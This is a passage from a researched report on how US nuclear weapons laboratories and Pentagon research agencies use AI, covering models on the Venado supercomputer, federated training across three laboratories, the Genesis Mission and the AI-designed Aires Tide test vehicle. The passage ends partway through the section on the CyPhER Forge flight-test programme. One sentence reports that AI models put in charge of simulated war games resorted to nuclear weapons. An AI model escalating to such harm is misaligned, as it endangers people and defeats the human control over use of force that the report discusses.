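# AI in Military and Weapons Research Laboratories and the Risk of a Capabilities Race

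## What do weapons laboratories do, and what would it mean for them to rely on AI?

A weapons laboratory is an institution that a state runs, directly or through contractors, to research, design, test or maintain weapons. Some work on conventional arms such as missiles and explosives. Others, such as Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, work on nuclear warheads. The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia, which engineers most of the other parts. Contractors operate all three for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy. NNSA also works against the spread of nuclear weapons and supplies reactors and fuel to the Navy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National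 Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

These laboratories have begun to run commercial AI models alongside the physics software they have written over decades. Los Alamos has put OpenAI's ChatGPT on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network (one approved for secret data and limited to people with clearance), according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). The work is part of the Genesis Mission, a US programme that links laboratory supercomputers and data with AI. The effect such models can have depends on how a weapon is developed and which steps a computer can take over.

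### From requirement to stockpile

NNSA and the Pentagon share responsibility for US nuclear weapons. In the defence magazine *War on the Rocks*, NNSA's administrator assigns NNSA the "nuclear explosive package" (the plutonium core, high explosives and initiators) and the Pentagon the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry it. NNSA's share is somewhat wider, because its sites design and produce the whole warhead. *Assessments of Nuclear Weapon Acquisitions* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, also lists neutron generators, gas transfer systems, and arming, fuzing and firing systems among the technologies in a weapon.

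The Pentagon first writes the "military characteristics", which fix a nuclear weapon's yield, operation and upkeep, and the "stockpile-to-target sequence", which describes the physical conditions it must survive between storage and target. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy then study concepts, judge whether they are feasible and estimate costs. During engineering development, the laboratories turn one option into a detailed design, using analysis, experiments and test hardware. Production engineers adapt that design for manufacture, and the plants build the first units. A joint team from the two departments decides whether those units meet the requirements, and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a senior body of the two departments, must authorise full production in writing. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear weapons life cycle* (2021) also covers maintenance in the stockpile, retirement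 and dismantlement.

Engineers compare candidate designs in computer simulations, build the promising ones and test the parts under the conditions described in the requirements. For a flight test, the laboratories and the military launch a close copy of the weapon, without its fissile material, from a missile or an aircraft. Each test vehicle costs $1–2 million, according to the administrator, and the laboratories must wait for a slot in the armed services' crowded schedule. Certification, the formal judgement that a weapon will meet its requirements, is based on evidence from simulation and testing, and on a series of design reviews, one of which the Pentagon convenes.

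The W80-4, which will replace a cruise-missile warhead that entered the stockpile in 1982, illustrates the pace of warhead development. NNSA's *W80-4 Life Extension Program Enters Phase 6.4, Production Engineering* (2023) reports that the programme passed its reviews and entered production engineering in March 2023. GAO counted 45 contractor teams working on the warhead's components. Of the 42 technologies that NNSA's cost office tracked in the programme, only 5 had reached the required level of readiness when development began, and NNSA officials told GAO that they find it hard to estimate how long a technology will take to become ready for manufacture. An AI tool that produces designs faster would speed up one part of this process but do little to solve the manufacturing problems.

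Most current US programmes refurbish an existing design. Of the five that GAO assessed, only the W93 follows the full sequence for a new weapon, which the United States has not completed since the Cold War.

### Computing in place of explosions

Nuclear laboratories needed large-scale computing before electronic computers existed. The first stage of a modern warhead works by implosion: high explosives squeeze a hollow plutonium shell until a chain reaction takes hold. Nobody can solve the equations of that motion with pen and paper. They are nonlinear, because the pressure in a material depends in a complicated way on its density and temperature, and the solution jumps wherever a shock wave passes. The way round is to move forward in small steps of time. Let $u_n$ be the state of the material at step $n$ (its density, velocity and temperature at every point) and let $F$ be the physical laws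 that fix how fast the state changes. In the simplest scheme,

$$u_{n+1} = u_n + \Delta t \, F(u_n),$$

and the computer repeats the sum until the implosion is over. Change the starting state $u_0$, and the same program tries out a different design.

The physicist Richard Feynman set the laboratory's human computers, working at desk calculators, against its new IBM punched-card machines. The two sides ran almost level for two days, and then the people tired. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) dates the contest to April 1944, while Vox places it in the autumn of 1943.

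In *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, Archer (2021) calls implosion probably the most difficult problem anyone was running on computing machines at the time. He notes that Los Alamos still buys some of the world's largest supercomputers to solve it.

For decades, a weapons laboratory could check its calculations by detonating a weapon. The United States has not done so since 1992, when it began a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* describes the policy that followed, called Stockpile Stewardship. Congress and the executive branch redirected the laboratories from developing new warheads to refurbishing old ones and finding better ways to judge safety and reliability without explosive tests. Physicists now make predictions with simulations, which they check against records of the old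 tests. They also take new measurements in smaller experiments, such as using explosives to shock amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction.

These substitutes work best for weapons that resemble the ones in the records. The more a new design differs from anything the United States exploded before 1992, the weaker the check on its simulation. Officials have sometimes disagreed about whether stewardship gives enough confidence even in the existing stockpile.

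The moratorium is a policy that a president can end. President Trump ordered nuclear testing to restart in October 2025, but the US government has still not made clear whether that includes nuclear explosions, according to a report in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The trade publication Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) found no line for nuclear weapons tests in NNSA's budget request for fiscal 2027. The large underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026) said its purpose was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. The laboratories therefore still depend on simulation, as they have since 1992.

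### Three kinds of AI

"AI" in a weapons laboratory can mean quite different software, and news reports seldom separate it.

A surrogate model is a trained model that approximates the output of a slow physics simulation at a fraction of the cost. Suppose a simulation $f$ takes the shape and speed of a nose cone, $x$, and computes the peak temperature at its tip, and suppose each run takes a day. The laboratory runs it for a few thousand values $x_i$ and then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network $g_\theta$ to make the total error

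$$\sum_i \left( g_\theta(x_i) - f(x_i) \right)^2$$

as small as it can. The network then estimates the temperature for a new shape in well under a second, so engineers can screen millions of shapes and save the full simulation for the best few. The surrogate inherits every mistake in $f$. For shapes unlike any in the training set, its output is close to a guess.

Generative design tools start with a requirement and produce candidate designs. NNSA's example is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that carries instruments but no nuclear material, to measure the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. According to the agency's administrator, engineers entered the specifications, the software returned thousands of initial options, simulations on a Livermore supercomputer narrowed them down, and people made the final choice after several rounds of refinement. The agency wants to advertise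 the project, so this account is better evidence of the method than of any savings.

Language models work with text and program code. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado for national security research. In a laboratory, such a model can write simulation code, plan a series of experiments or search old records. Searching old records may be more important than it sounds, because the laboratories hold decades of archived data, much of it raw or unstructured.

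The three categories overlap, and their labels describe tasks better than they describe products. For example, the software that designed Aires Tide was a commercial frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable at the time, but it was doing generative design.

An "agent" is a model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal a person has given it. It takes an action, such as running a program or opening a file, and uses the result to choose the next one. It continues until it reaches the goal or gives up, without a person approving each step. A chatbot might suggest settings for a simulation that an engineer then runs, but an agent could enter the settings, start the run, read the output and change the design before the engineer looked again.

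### What would stop if the AI were off tomorrow?

A laboratory can use AI without needing it, but people easily confuse the two. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would stop if somebody switched the AI off tomorrow.

A laboratory is merely using AI if little of its work would stop without it. For example, an engineer who had a chatbot tidy her code would go back to tidying it herself. The laboratory depends on AI for some tasks if losing it would interrupt them but leave the laboratory with the people, software and time to finish them to the required standard. The loss would disrupt its work for a few months. The laboratory relies on AI if it could no longer do the work, or check it, at the required speed or quality without AI.

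In March 1944, before the IBM machines arrived at Los Alamos, the human computers ran the implosion procedure by hand to test it, and Lewis notes that hand computing continued there until the mid-1950s. For some years, people at the laboratory could still do the machines' kind of arithmetic themselves, though slowly. No group of people could reproduce a modern weapons simulation by hand. By the switch-off test, the nuclear laboratories have relied on supercomputers for a long time, and more heavily since 1992. It is much harder to tell from outside whether they rely on AI.

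A laboratory can also come to rely on AI without installing anything new, because managers set the "required speed". If they shorten a schedule on the assumption that AI will do part of the work, the old method becomes too slow, even though everyone still remembers it. There is pressure to shorten schedules. Williams (2026), NNSA's administrator, told the House Armed Services Committee that the agency would no longer define itself only by scientific stewardship and would focus on producing weapons "at speed". Reliance can also develop as staff lose tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and never fully write down, which fades when nobody practises it.

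A Vox reporter who visited Los Alamos in January 2026 wrote that its scientists "increasingly rely" on AI tools for their most ambitious research. This is decent evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't establish whether those scientists could finish the same work on the same deadline without the tools.

### Designing a weapon and deciding to fire it

Much public worry about AI and nuclear weapons concerns launch decisions. Researchers have put AI models in charge of simulated war games, and several of the models resorted to nuclear weapons. NNSA's administrator responds that designing and building warheads is separate from deciding to use them, which only the president can do. The distinction is sound because a design error can surface in a simulation, a review or a flight test years before the weapon enters service, whereas a commander may have minutes to catch a bad recommendation to fire.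 A model's behavior in a war game is therefore weak evidence of whether it can shape a nose cone, and vice versa.

Weapons research and decisions about using weapons are separate tasks, but some institutions contribute to both. CSIS reports that researchers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, are developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control, which would inform decisions about use.

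### The claims in dispute

Public argument about AI in weapons research mostly concerns three claims. The first is that laboratories use AI for weapons work itself, beyond office tasks and open science. The second, known as the lagging-indicator argument, is that public chatbots show what military AI could do some time ago, and that the laboratories now have something newer. The third is that all this drives a race. NNSA's administrator accepts a form of this third claim. He denies that the United States is in an arms race with Russia or China but says it is in a "capabilities race", which here means a competition to be first to develop a new kind of weapon or military technology, rather than to build more of an existing kind.

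The claims are largely independent. A laboratory could design weapons with a model no better than the one sold to the public, which would make the first claim true and the second false. A race requires only that governments believe their rivals are ahead.

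## What do the United States nuclear weapons laboratories use AI for?

The United States is the easiest place to test the claim that laboratories use AI for weapons work itself, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia publish a fair amount about their computing, though much less about what the AI has achieved. Most of the public record comes from NNSA, the laboratories and the AI companies, which all want the work to look like a success.

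### OpenAI's model on Venado

In May 2024, Sandia National Laboratories opened SandiaAI Chat to its staff. It was the first chat-based generative AI in the nuclear security enterprise, according to AFCEA's *Sandia National Laboratories Develops Generative AI Platform*. Staff could ask it about sensitive but unclassified matters because Sandia kept the questions and answers away from companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

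On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI to install the company's latest reasoning models on Venado, where researchers from all three laboratories would share them. Los Alamos also planned to move the machine to a classified network. It gave mostly civilian examples of future work, including treating disease, protecting the power grid, developing energy and doing basic physics. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) gives nearly the same list but adds the laboratories' nuclear security programme, which it describes as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. The company promised to review those uses selectively and to have researchers with security clearances advise on safety. Neither list includes or rules out designing weapons or the vehicles that test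 them, and by 2026 NNSA was crediting a commercial model with design work of that kind.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. According to Vox, the cases held the weights of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever holds them can run the model on a machine with no internet connection.

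The date of the network move is slightly uncertain. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), posted on 15 May, describes the move as already under way, whereas Vox puts it in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado after the move. ChatGPT subscribers had by then been using the same model for about four months.

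Los Alamos said that Venado would now be used for applications such as studying how plutonium ages and ensuring that guardrails against biological threats work. Ageing matters because the plutonium cores of US warheads are decades old. The metal is radioactive, and each decaying atom leaves helium behind and knocks neighbouring atoms out of place, so engineers need to know whether an old core will still implode as designed. Among the uses that Los Alamos has named for Venado, the study of plutonium ageing is the closest to the nuclear part of a warhead. But Los Alamos did not explain what o3 contributes to it, and does not appear to have published a finding about plutonium that it credits to the model. Teresa Robbins, NNSA's acting administrator at the time, gave a broader list of current work with AI: analysing diagnostic data, planning experiments and improving how facilities run.

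Staff type questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as the public does. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Grider runs the machines, so he can see how heavily people use the model, but he is less able to judge whether their projects would stop without it.

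Other software does some of the work that readers might credit to the chatbot. For example, Grider's statement to Vox that Los Alamos can give a simulated weapon "the disease that we want and then blow it up 1000 different ways" describes a physics simulation. A language model could help someone write the code for such a run or interpret the output, but the simulation calculates the explosion. Vox also reports that the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests are now training data for AI. Los Alamos did not mention retraining o3 on those records when it announced the model, and a language model can search and summarise documents it was not trained on.

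The move to a classified network cut off a number of scientific projects that had been using Venado. Los Alamos does not appear to have announced a newer OpenAI model on the machine since August 2025. OpenAI later signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy under the Genesis Mission, covering basic and applied research in general terms.

Livermore chose a different supplier, Anthropic, and in July 2025 gave the whole laboratory access to Claude for Enterprise, a version of Anthropic's chatbot for organisations. Washington Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025) lists nuclear deterrence among the fields Claude would serve, along with energy, materials science and climate. It is unclear whether Claude also runs on Livermore's classified networks. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025)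 reports that Anthropic and NNSA had by then worked for more than a year on ways to deploy it safely in top secret environments, but this does not show that they had a working system. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, reported in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*, may since have changed the arrangement.

### One model from three sets of data

The three laboratories have also been building their own language model, called Chandler. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, says in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) that they are doing so because commercial models often give poor answers to questions about NNSA's work, as their developers have never had access to the laboratories' specialised data. Neither he nor Sandia has published test scores to support this, but it is plausible, since a model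 is unlikely to give accurate details of an experiment whose results were kept secret.

The usual remedy is to let a commercial model look up the relevant documents before it answers. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, a set of slides from Sandia, explains why that does not go far enough here. Each laboratory holds data that it cannot easily share even with the other two, so no single model can look everything up. The laboratories therefore want to share what a model learns from the data without sharing the data. The technique is called federated learning, and in its simplest form it works like this:

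1. All three laboratories start with identical copies of an existing model. They used Meta's Llama 3 family, whose weights anyone can download.
2. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents, on its own computers.
3. Each sends the changed weights to a central server. The documents stay where they are.
4. The server averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back, and the laboratories begin the next round from there.

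Let $w_t$ be the full list of weights at the start of round $t$, and let $w_t^{\text{LA}}$, $w_t^{\text{LL}}$ and $w_t^{\text{S}}$ be the lists that Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have at the end of it. Then

$$w_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(w_t^{\text{LA}} + w_t^{\text{LL}} + w_t^{\text{S}}\right).$$

If a weight finishes the round at 0.20 at Los Alamos, 0.26 at Livermore and 0.23 at Sandia, all three start the next round with the average, 0.23. Carlson notes that the laboratories' real data are not evenly balanced among them. A common adjustment is to give a laboratory with more text a larger share in the average.

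The team also tried having a randomly chosen laboratory combine the weights each round instead of averaging them centrally. This took too much memory for the larger models, because the laboratory doing the averaging must hold several copies of the model at once, and one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model occupies about 130 gigabytes.

To see whether the method worked, the team trained models of different sizes on about 2 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of scientific preprints and split the text three ways. Carlson reports these training times:

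| Model size (parameters) | All the text in one place | Sandia's third alone | Three laboratories together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | unfinished in August 2026 |

The largest model was not the slowest because it ran on 64 chips, while the smaller ones ran on 4. With no overhead, three laboratories working in parallel should need about as long as Sandia needed for its third. At 8 billion parameters they took nearly twice that, partly because they had to exchange weights and perhaps because jobs waited in queues. Carlson also lists reliability problems. The laboratories must stay synchronized throughout a run, although they are active for only a small part of it, and a lost connection can make the training fail.

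The laboratories have shown that they can train one model together, but not that it helps anyone design or maintain a weapon. The timed runs used public papers, which let the team compare the joint model with one trained in the ordinary way, but the slides include no scores from that comparison. The real laboratory data are a separate set, and Sandia's initial share was about 150 million tokens, less than a tenth of the public set.

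Secrecy is another open problem. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training text, so a laboratory that receives the averaged weights might be able to extract another laboratory's data from them. Sandia Lab News reports that researchers are still working to stop the model from memorising or reproducing its training data. This matters more if the data are secret, and Si Hammond, who directs NNSA's advanced computing programme, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified datasets.

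Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes a project intended to shorten the modernisation of nuclear weapons, which takes over a decade. Nothing published about the project so far provides evidence on whether it will do so.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge of it. Vox reports that the official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The department initially announced $320 million for the mission. A year later, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, some 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar support. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White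 House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and the mission's director, Darío Gil, said that money was limiting what the mission could do.

Although most public descriptions of Genesis are about science, Scoles (2026), in *Trump’s Genesis Mission is putting AI to work on nuclear weapons*, found that seven of the 26 challenges the department published concern nuclear weapons and national security. Several are defensive. AI would combine sensor readings, simulations and intelligence to detect a nuclear or radiological attack, help analysts trace radioactive material to its source, and scan satellite images for signs that someone is moving such material illicitly. Others concern the arsenal itself, such as using AI to search the department's archive of classified experiments and weapons tests for information about how ageing warheads behave.

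NNSA administrator Brandon Williams wrote in War on the Rocks that the laboratories will use Genesis to improve warhead designs, discover new strategic materials and speed up production (*This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, 2026). In comments to Vox, Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, wondered whether AI could help find a high explosive that does not go off when dropped, or one that contains no toxic chemicals.

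It is hard to tell how far the weapons challenges have progressed. The Genesis projects that the laboratories announced in 2026 are nearly all in other fields. Livermore leads ten, on subjects such as fusion, biology and quantum technology, and the 13 that Los Alamos and Sandia lead include work on fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). Weapons projects may be going ahead in secret, or they may be waiting for usable data. Gil told FedScoop that getting datasets ready for AI still takes a huge effort, and that making a file downloadable does not make it ready.

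Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Scoles he sees all this as the next step in a long history of weapons computing. In his view, AI "is just another way of doing computers". He thinks its possible nuclear uses range from the harmless, such as correcting a memo's grammar, to the stupid, such as letting a machine decide whether to launch. Scoles places the Genesis plans somewhere in between.

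### Aires Tide

The most detailed account of AI in design work at the laboratories is about Aires Tide, a cone-shaped flight test vehicle about 11 feet long. NNSA built the vehicle, which is not a weapon, as a proof of concept and to make flight tests cheaper and easier to schedule.

The design began with a commercial frontier model on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to the internet or to any less secure network. The supplier had adjusted the model's guardrails (the restrictions on what it will help with) for national security work. Williams does not name the supplier in War on the Rocks, but it was probably OpenAI. He writes that an industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos getting its model onto Venado, and OpenAI is the only company that Los Alamos has announced as the source of a model there.

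The model produced thousands of options from the engineers' specifications, and simulations on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, narrowed them down. After several rounds of refinement, people chose the final design and checked it against the original requirements. Livermore also used AI to optimise the payload, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL*.

This account omits how the language model turned a specification into a shape. It may have proposed geometries directly, or it may have written code that varied the length, width and taper of a cone within set limits. Engineers have long used optimisation software to vary dimensions in this way without a language model. Williams calls the machine the vehicle's "principal designer", but outsiders cannot judge how much of the design was the machine's work without knowing how it produced the shape.

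A plant in Albuquerque then printed the vehicle in metal. The printer spreads a thin layer of powdered Inconel, a strong, heat-resistant alloy of nickel and chromium. Eight one-kilowatt lasers fuse the powder where the part should be solid, and the printer adds the next layer. The sections of the cone fit inside one another like Russian dolls, so the plant could print them all at once in a block 18 inches high, and workers then assembled them to full length. This saved a lot of time, but it did not depend on AI.

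In May 2026 the laboratories dropped Aires Tide twice from 32,000 feet over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. NNSA (2026) reported that both tests succeeded, but the agency has not said what counted as success. A drop from that height is much less demanding than a warhead's return from space on a ballistic missile. The drops do show that a design made with AI stayed intact in the air and that the laboratories took it from specification to flight.

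NNSA says that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with "traditional manufacturing". In War on the Rocks, Williams estimates "perhaps a tenfold reduction in cost per flight test", which would lower the cost of an ordinary test vehicle from his estimate of $1–2 million to $100,000–200,000. The two figures may not conflict, because NNSA's is for developing a product and Williams's is for each test.

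Both figures, including "seven times faster", describe a whole project in which AI was one of several changes, so neither measures the effect of AI alone. NNSA does not identify the older vehicle it used for comparison, or say whether the costs include the engineers' salaries, the time on two of the world's most powerful computers, or the year spent installing the model. No public study of a baseline appears to exist. Williams attributes the tenfold saving to developing the vehicle in-house, and printing must account for part of the rest. To isolate the AI's share, NNSA would need a second team to design a vehicle to the same specification, with the same printer and simulations but no language model.

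### A classified cloud and two new machines

By July 2026 NNSA had authorised its first cloud environment for secret data and for restricted data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapon design. It set up the environment with Amazon Web Services. A cloud supplier can in principle add new models and hardware as they appear, whereas a model delivered in a briefcase stays the same until someone brings a newer one. Williams explained the reasoning at an Amazon event, as reported in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He said that NNSA was the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years, but that private investment in AI now far exceeds the government's, and an agency that takes five to seven years to buy a system cannot keep up. NNSA has said that the cloud will support Genesis, but it has not reported any weapons work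 done there.

Los Alamos is also getting two supercomputers designed with AI in mind, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open scientific research. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. They are meant to run both conventional simulations and AI agents. Williams predicted that the new systems, which are not yet complete, would cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes".

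The schedule for Mission and Vision has probably slipped. When Vox visited in January 2026, the plan was to have both machines running that summer. In July, NNSA (2026) announced that only a first server would arrive over the summer, for testing, and that it expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. ExecutiveGov's *LANL Transitions Most Production Computing to OpenCHAMI* gives 2027 for Mission and 2028 for Vision. Until then, Venado remains the main machine known to run a frontier model for classified work at Los Alamos.

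### How good is the evidence for each use?

The reported uses fall into three groups: those with a published result, those that officials have mentioned without giving a result, and those still being planned. "Result" here means any described outcome, even if only the laboratory vouches for it.

Besides taking part in Aires Tide, Livermore researchers built a camera system that uses AI to measure a 3D-printed part layer by layer during printing, and they tried it on a production-scale component too large for an ordinary CT scan. They also tested a team of AI agents that explores unfamiliar scientific data and builds tools to display it. Another Livermore project uses agents to set up, repair and tune programs on supercomputers, but the laboratory has published no figure for the time this saves. Sandia National Laboratories says its staff are evaluating language models for modernising old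 scientific code and for capturing knowledge in the nuclear deterrence programme.

| Group | Use | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | Designing a flight test vehicle | Aires Tide flew twice |
| Published result | Training one model across three laboratories | Finished runs at 1 and 8 billion parameters, on public papers |
| Published result | Inspecting 3D-printed parts | A trial on one large component |
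| Published result | Exploring and displaying scientific data | Tests on problems from several disciplines |
| Stated | Studying plutonium ageing; guardrails against biological threats | Los Alamos announcement of August 2025 |
| Stated | Analysing diagnostic data, planning experiments, running facilities | Acting administrator's statement in 2025 |
| Stated | Research help in many fields, including nuclear deterrence | Claude at Livermore |
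| Stated | Answering sensitive but unclassified questions | SandiaAI Chat |
| Stated | Setting up and tuning supercomputer programs | A working system at Livermore, with no published saving |
| Stated | Modernising code and capturing knowledge | An evaluation at Sandia |
| Planned | Searching the archive of weapons tests | Genesis challenge |
| Planned | Detecting attacks, tracing radioactive material, spotting illicit movements | Genesis challenges |
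| Planned | Improving warhead designs, finding new materials, speeding up production | Administrator's article |
| Planned | Finding safer high explosives | An idea from a Los Alamos official |
| Planned | Training joint models of physical equations | Sandia is adapting the software it used for Chandler |
| Planned | Running AI agents on Mission and Vision | Machines due in 2027 and 2028 |

None of the four published results concerns the nuclear part of a weapon, and work on warhead designs appears only among the plans. This may be because the laboratories have results they cannot publish or because the work has barely started, and the public record doesn't show which.

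### Upkeep or new weapons?

Critics of Genesis see this gap in the record as a problem in itself. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, points out in *Project Genesis at LLNL* that the laboratory combines classified data, experimental facilities and computing power, and uses them both to maintain the stockpile and to advance nuclear weapons work. It concludes that Livermore's part in Genesis deserves close public attention. The same critique appeared as the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability's *Project Genesis at LLNL*, with a subtitle warning of "the Next Oversight Gap".

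NNSA responds that people remain in charge. Williams writes that AI can support human experts but never replace their judgement and accountability, and Livermore emphasises validation and responsible use. The Aires Tide account fits this, since people chose the final design. But human control inside a laboratory does not address the critics' complaint about who outside can check the work. Members of Congress and reviewers with clearances may see results that the public cannot, so secrecy alone doesn't prove that nobody outside can check the work, but the public has to take their word for it.

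A related argument concerns a $1.2 billion computing centre that Los Alamos and the University of Michigan plan to build in Michigan. Most of the building would go to Los Alamos. In Truthout's *Resistance Grows Against Michigan Data Center That Would Fuel Nuclear Weapons Research*, Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that universities have long worked with the weapons laboratories, but that the level of classification here may be new. He thinks this suggests a more aggressive approach to weapons science. The project's leader, Steve Ceccio, replies that researchers from many disciplines could use the university's share. Spaulding's inference is fairly weak on its own, because looking after existing warheads also requires classified computing.

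NNSA's own statements give the critics better evidence. Williams writes that he wants the enterprise to speed up planned warhead upgrades and devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons beyond the program of record", meaning weapons beyond those the government has already planned and approved. He names AI as the main technology for working that fast.

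## What is known about AI in other military research, in the United States and abroad?

Most American weapons research takes place outside NNSA, mainly in the Pentagon's research agencies, the armed services' laboratories and the companies that build the equipment. These organizations publish plans far more often than results, and most other governments publish little of either.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

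The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memo dated 9 January. The memo orders seven "pace-setting projects" under three headings: warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise" (mostly office work). One project gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models, and another develops AI agents for battle management. Weapons research has no heading of its own, but two other projects, Open Arsenal and Ender's Foundry, are closer to research.

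The memo describes Open Arsenal in one line, as an effort to turn technical intelligence into new capabilities faster, "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Technical intelligence is what analysts learn about foreign equipment, such as by taking apart a captured missile or recording a radar's signals. The Department of War used the same slogan in its press release, again without naming a weapon.

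Taken literally, the slogan probably fits software and very little else. If an aircraft picks up a radar signal that nobody has seen before, analysts must recognise that it is new and work out what the radar does, and then engineers must write a jamming response, test it and load it onto other aircraft. AI might shorten each of those steps because they all handle data or software, so finishing in hours would be plausible. A longer-range missile, by contrast, needs a new motor, a casing and a production line. According to DARPA's *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, major defence programmes take an average of 12 years to deliver.

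Officials have added only a few details since. Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Open Arsenal would help break down the barriers between "Title 10" and "Title 50" data, which are held under separate laws for the armed forces and for intelligence work. His description suggests that the first problem is getting engineers access to the intelligence. His deputy, Andrew Mapes, still spoke of the project in the future tense in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). In June the office, then called CDAO, supported a four-day Navy hackathon in San Diego. Service members and technology companies were to build working software there for projects including Open Arsenal, which also fits the narrower reading.

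For Ender's Foundry, the memo calls for faster AI-enabled simulation and two feedback loops, "sim-dev" and "sim-ops", which presumably carry lessons from simulated fighting back to the people who develop equipment and those who operate it. Stanley describes an environment for inventing tactics and improving how people and machines work together, using data from live exercises. DARPA's *DISCORD*, a programme to build a "tactics engine", is the part that has reached the contracting stage. The software would combine live sensor data with detailed simulation, offer a commander several quite different plans, and revise them as the situation changed. It would help commanders use existing weapons. Simulated battles could also influence design, for instance if they showed that a cheaper drone with half the range was good enough, but DARPA does not list this among DISCORD's aims.

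The memo required users to demonstrate each project within six months, by 9 July 2026. DARPA was accepting proposals for DISCORD until that day. It is unclear whether Ender's Foundry or Open Arsenal met the deadline in some other way. In May, Stanley gave Congress figures for other work, such as 1.2 million users for the department's chatbot platform, but none for these two projects.

Besides the seven projects, the memo orders the department to speed up special initiatives listed in a classified annex and to use the computing that the Genesis Mission provides. Even the public part of the strategy has since become harder to follow. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language, and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization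 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) points out that the new name marks no technical advance. It also reports that the office had removed its current priorities and structure from its website, which by late November listed only two officials.

The AI office and DARPA both now come under the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (Michael, 2026), he told Congress that he had cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six, including applied AI and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. In the section on hypersonics, he credits recent progress to materials, manufacturing and reusable test vehicles, one of which flew twice in 24 days, and he doesn't mention AI there. Because the statement is short, the omission is only weak evidence that AI has contributed little to hypersonics,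 but an official so keen on AI would have had good reason to advertise a success.

### An AI agent for flight tests

Of DARPA's programmes, CyPhER Forge has the fullest explanation of how AI might speed up the development of a weapon. DARPA wants to fly fewer tests, whereas NNSA tried to make flight tests cheaper by building a less expensive vehicle, Aires Tide.

Its call for proposals cites a RAND Corporation study from 2004, which found that flight tests can take up to a quarter of an aircraft's development cost and more than half of its development time. Test pilots fly thousands of planned conditions by hand, often repeating them, so that engineers can spot-check a computer model of the aircraft. The engineers use less than 5% of the data they collect, according to DARPA. The programme would replace the fixed list of conditions with a loop:

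1. Engineers build a "digital twin" of the aircraft from surrogate models, and the twin attaches an estimate of its own error to each prediction.
2. An AI agent searches for the manoeuvre that would teach the engineers most, within a level of risk that people have set.
3. The agent flies the manoeuvre.
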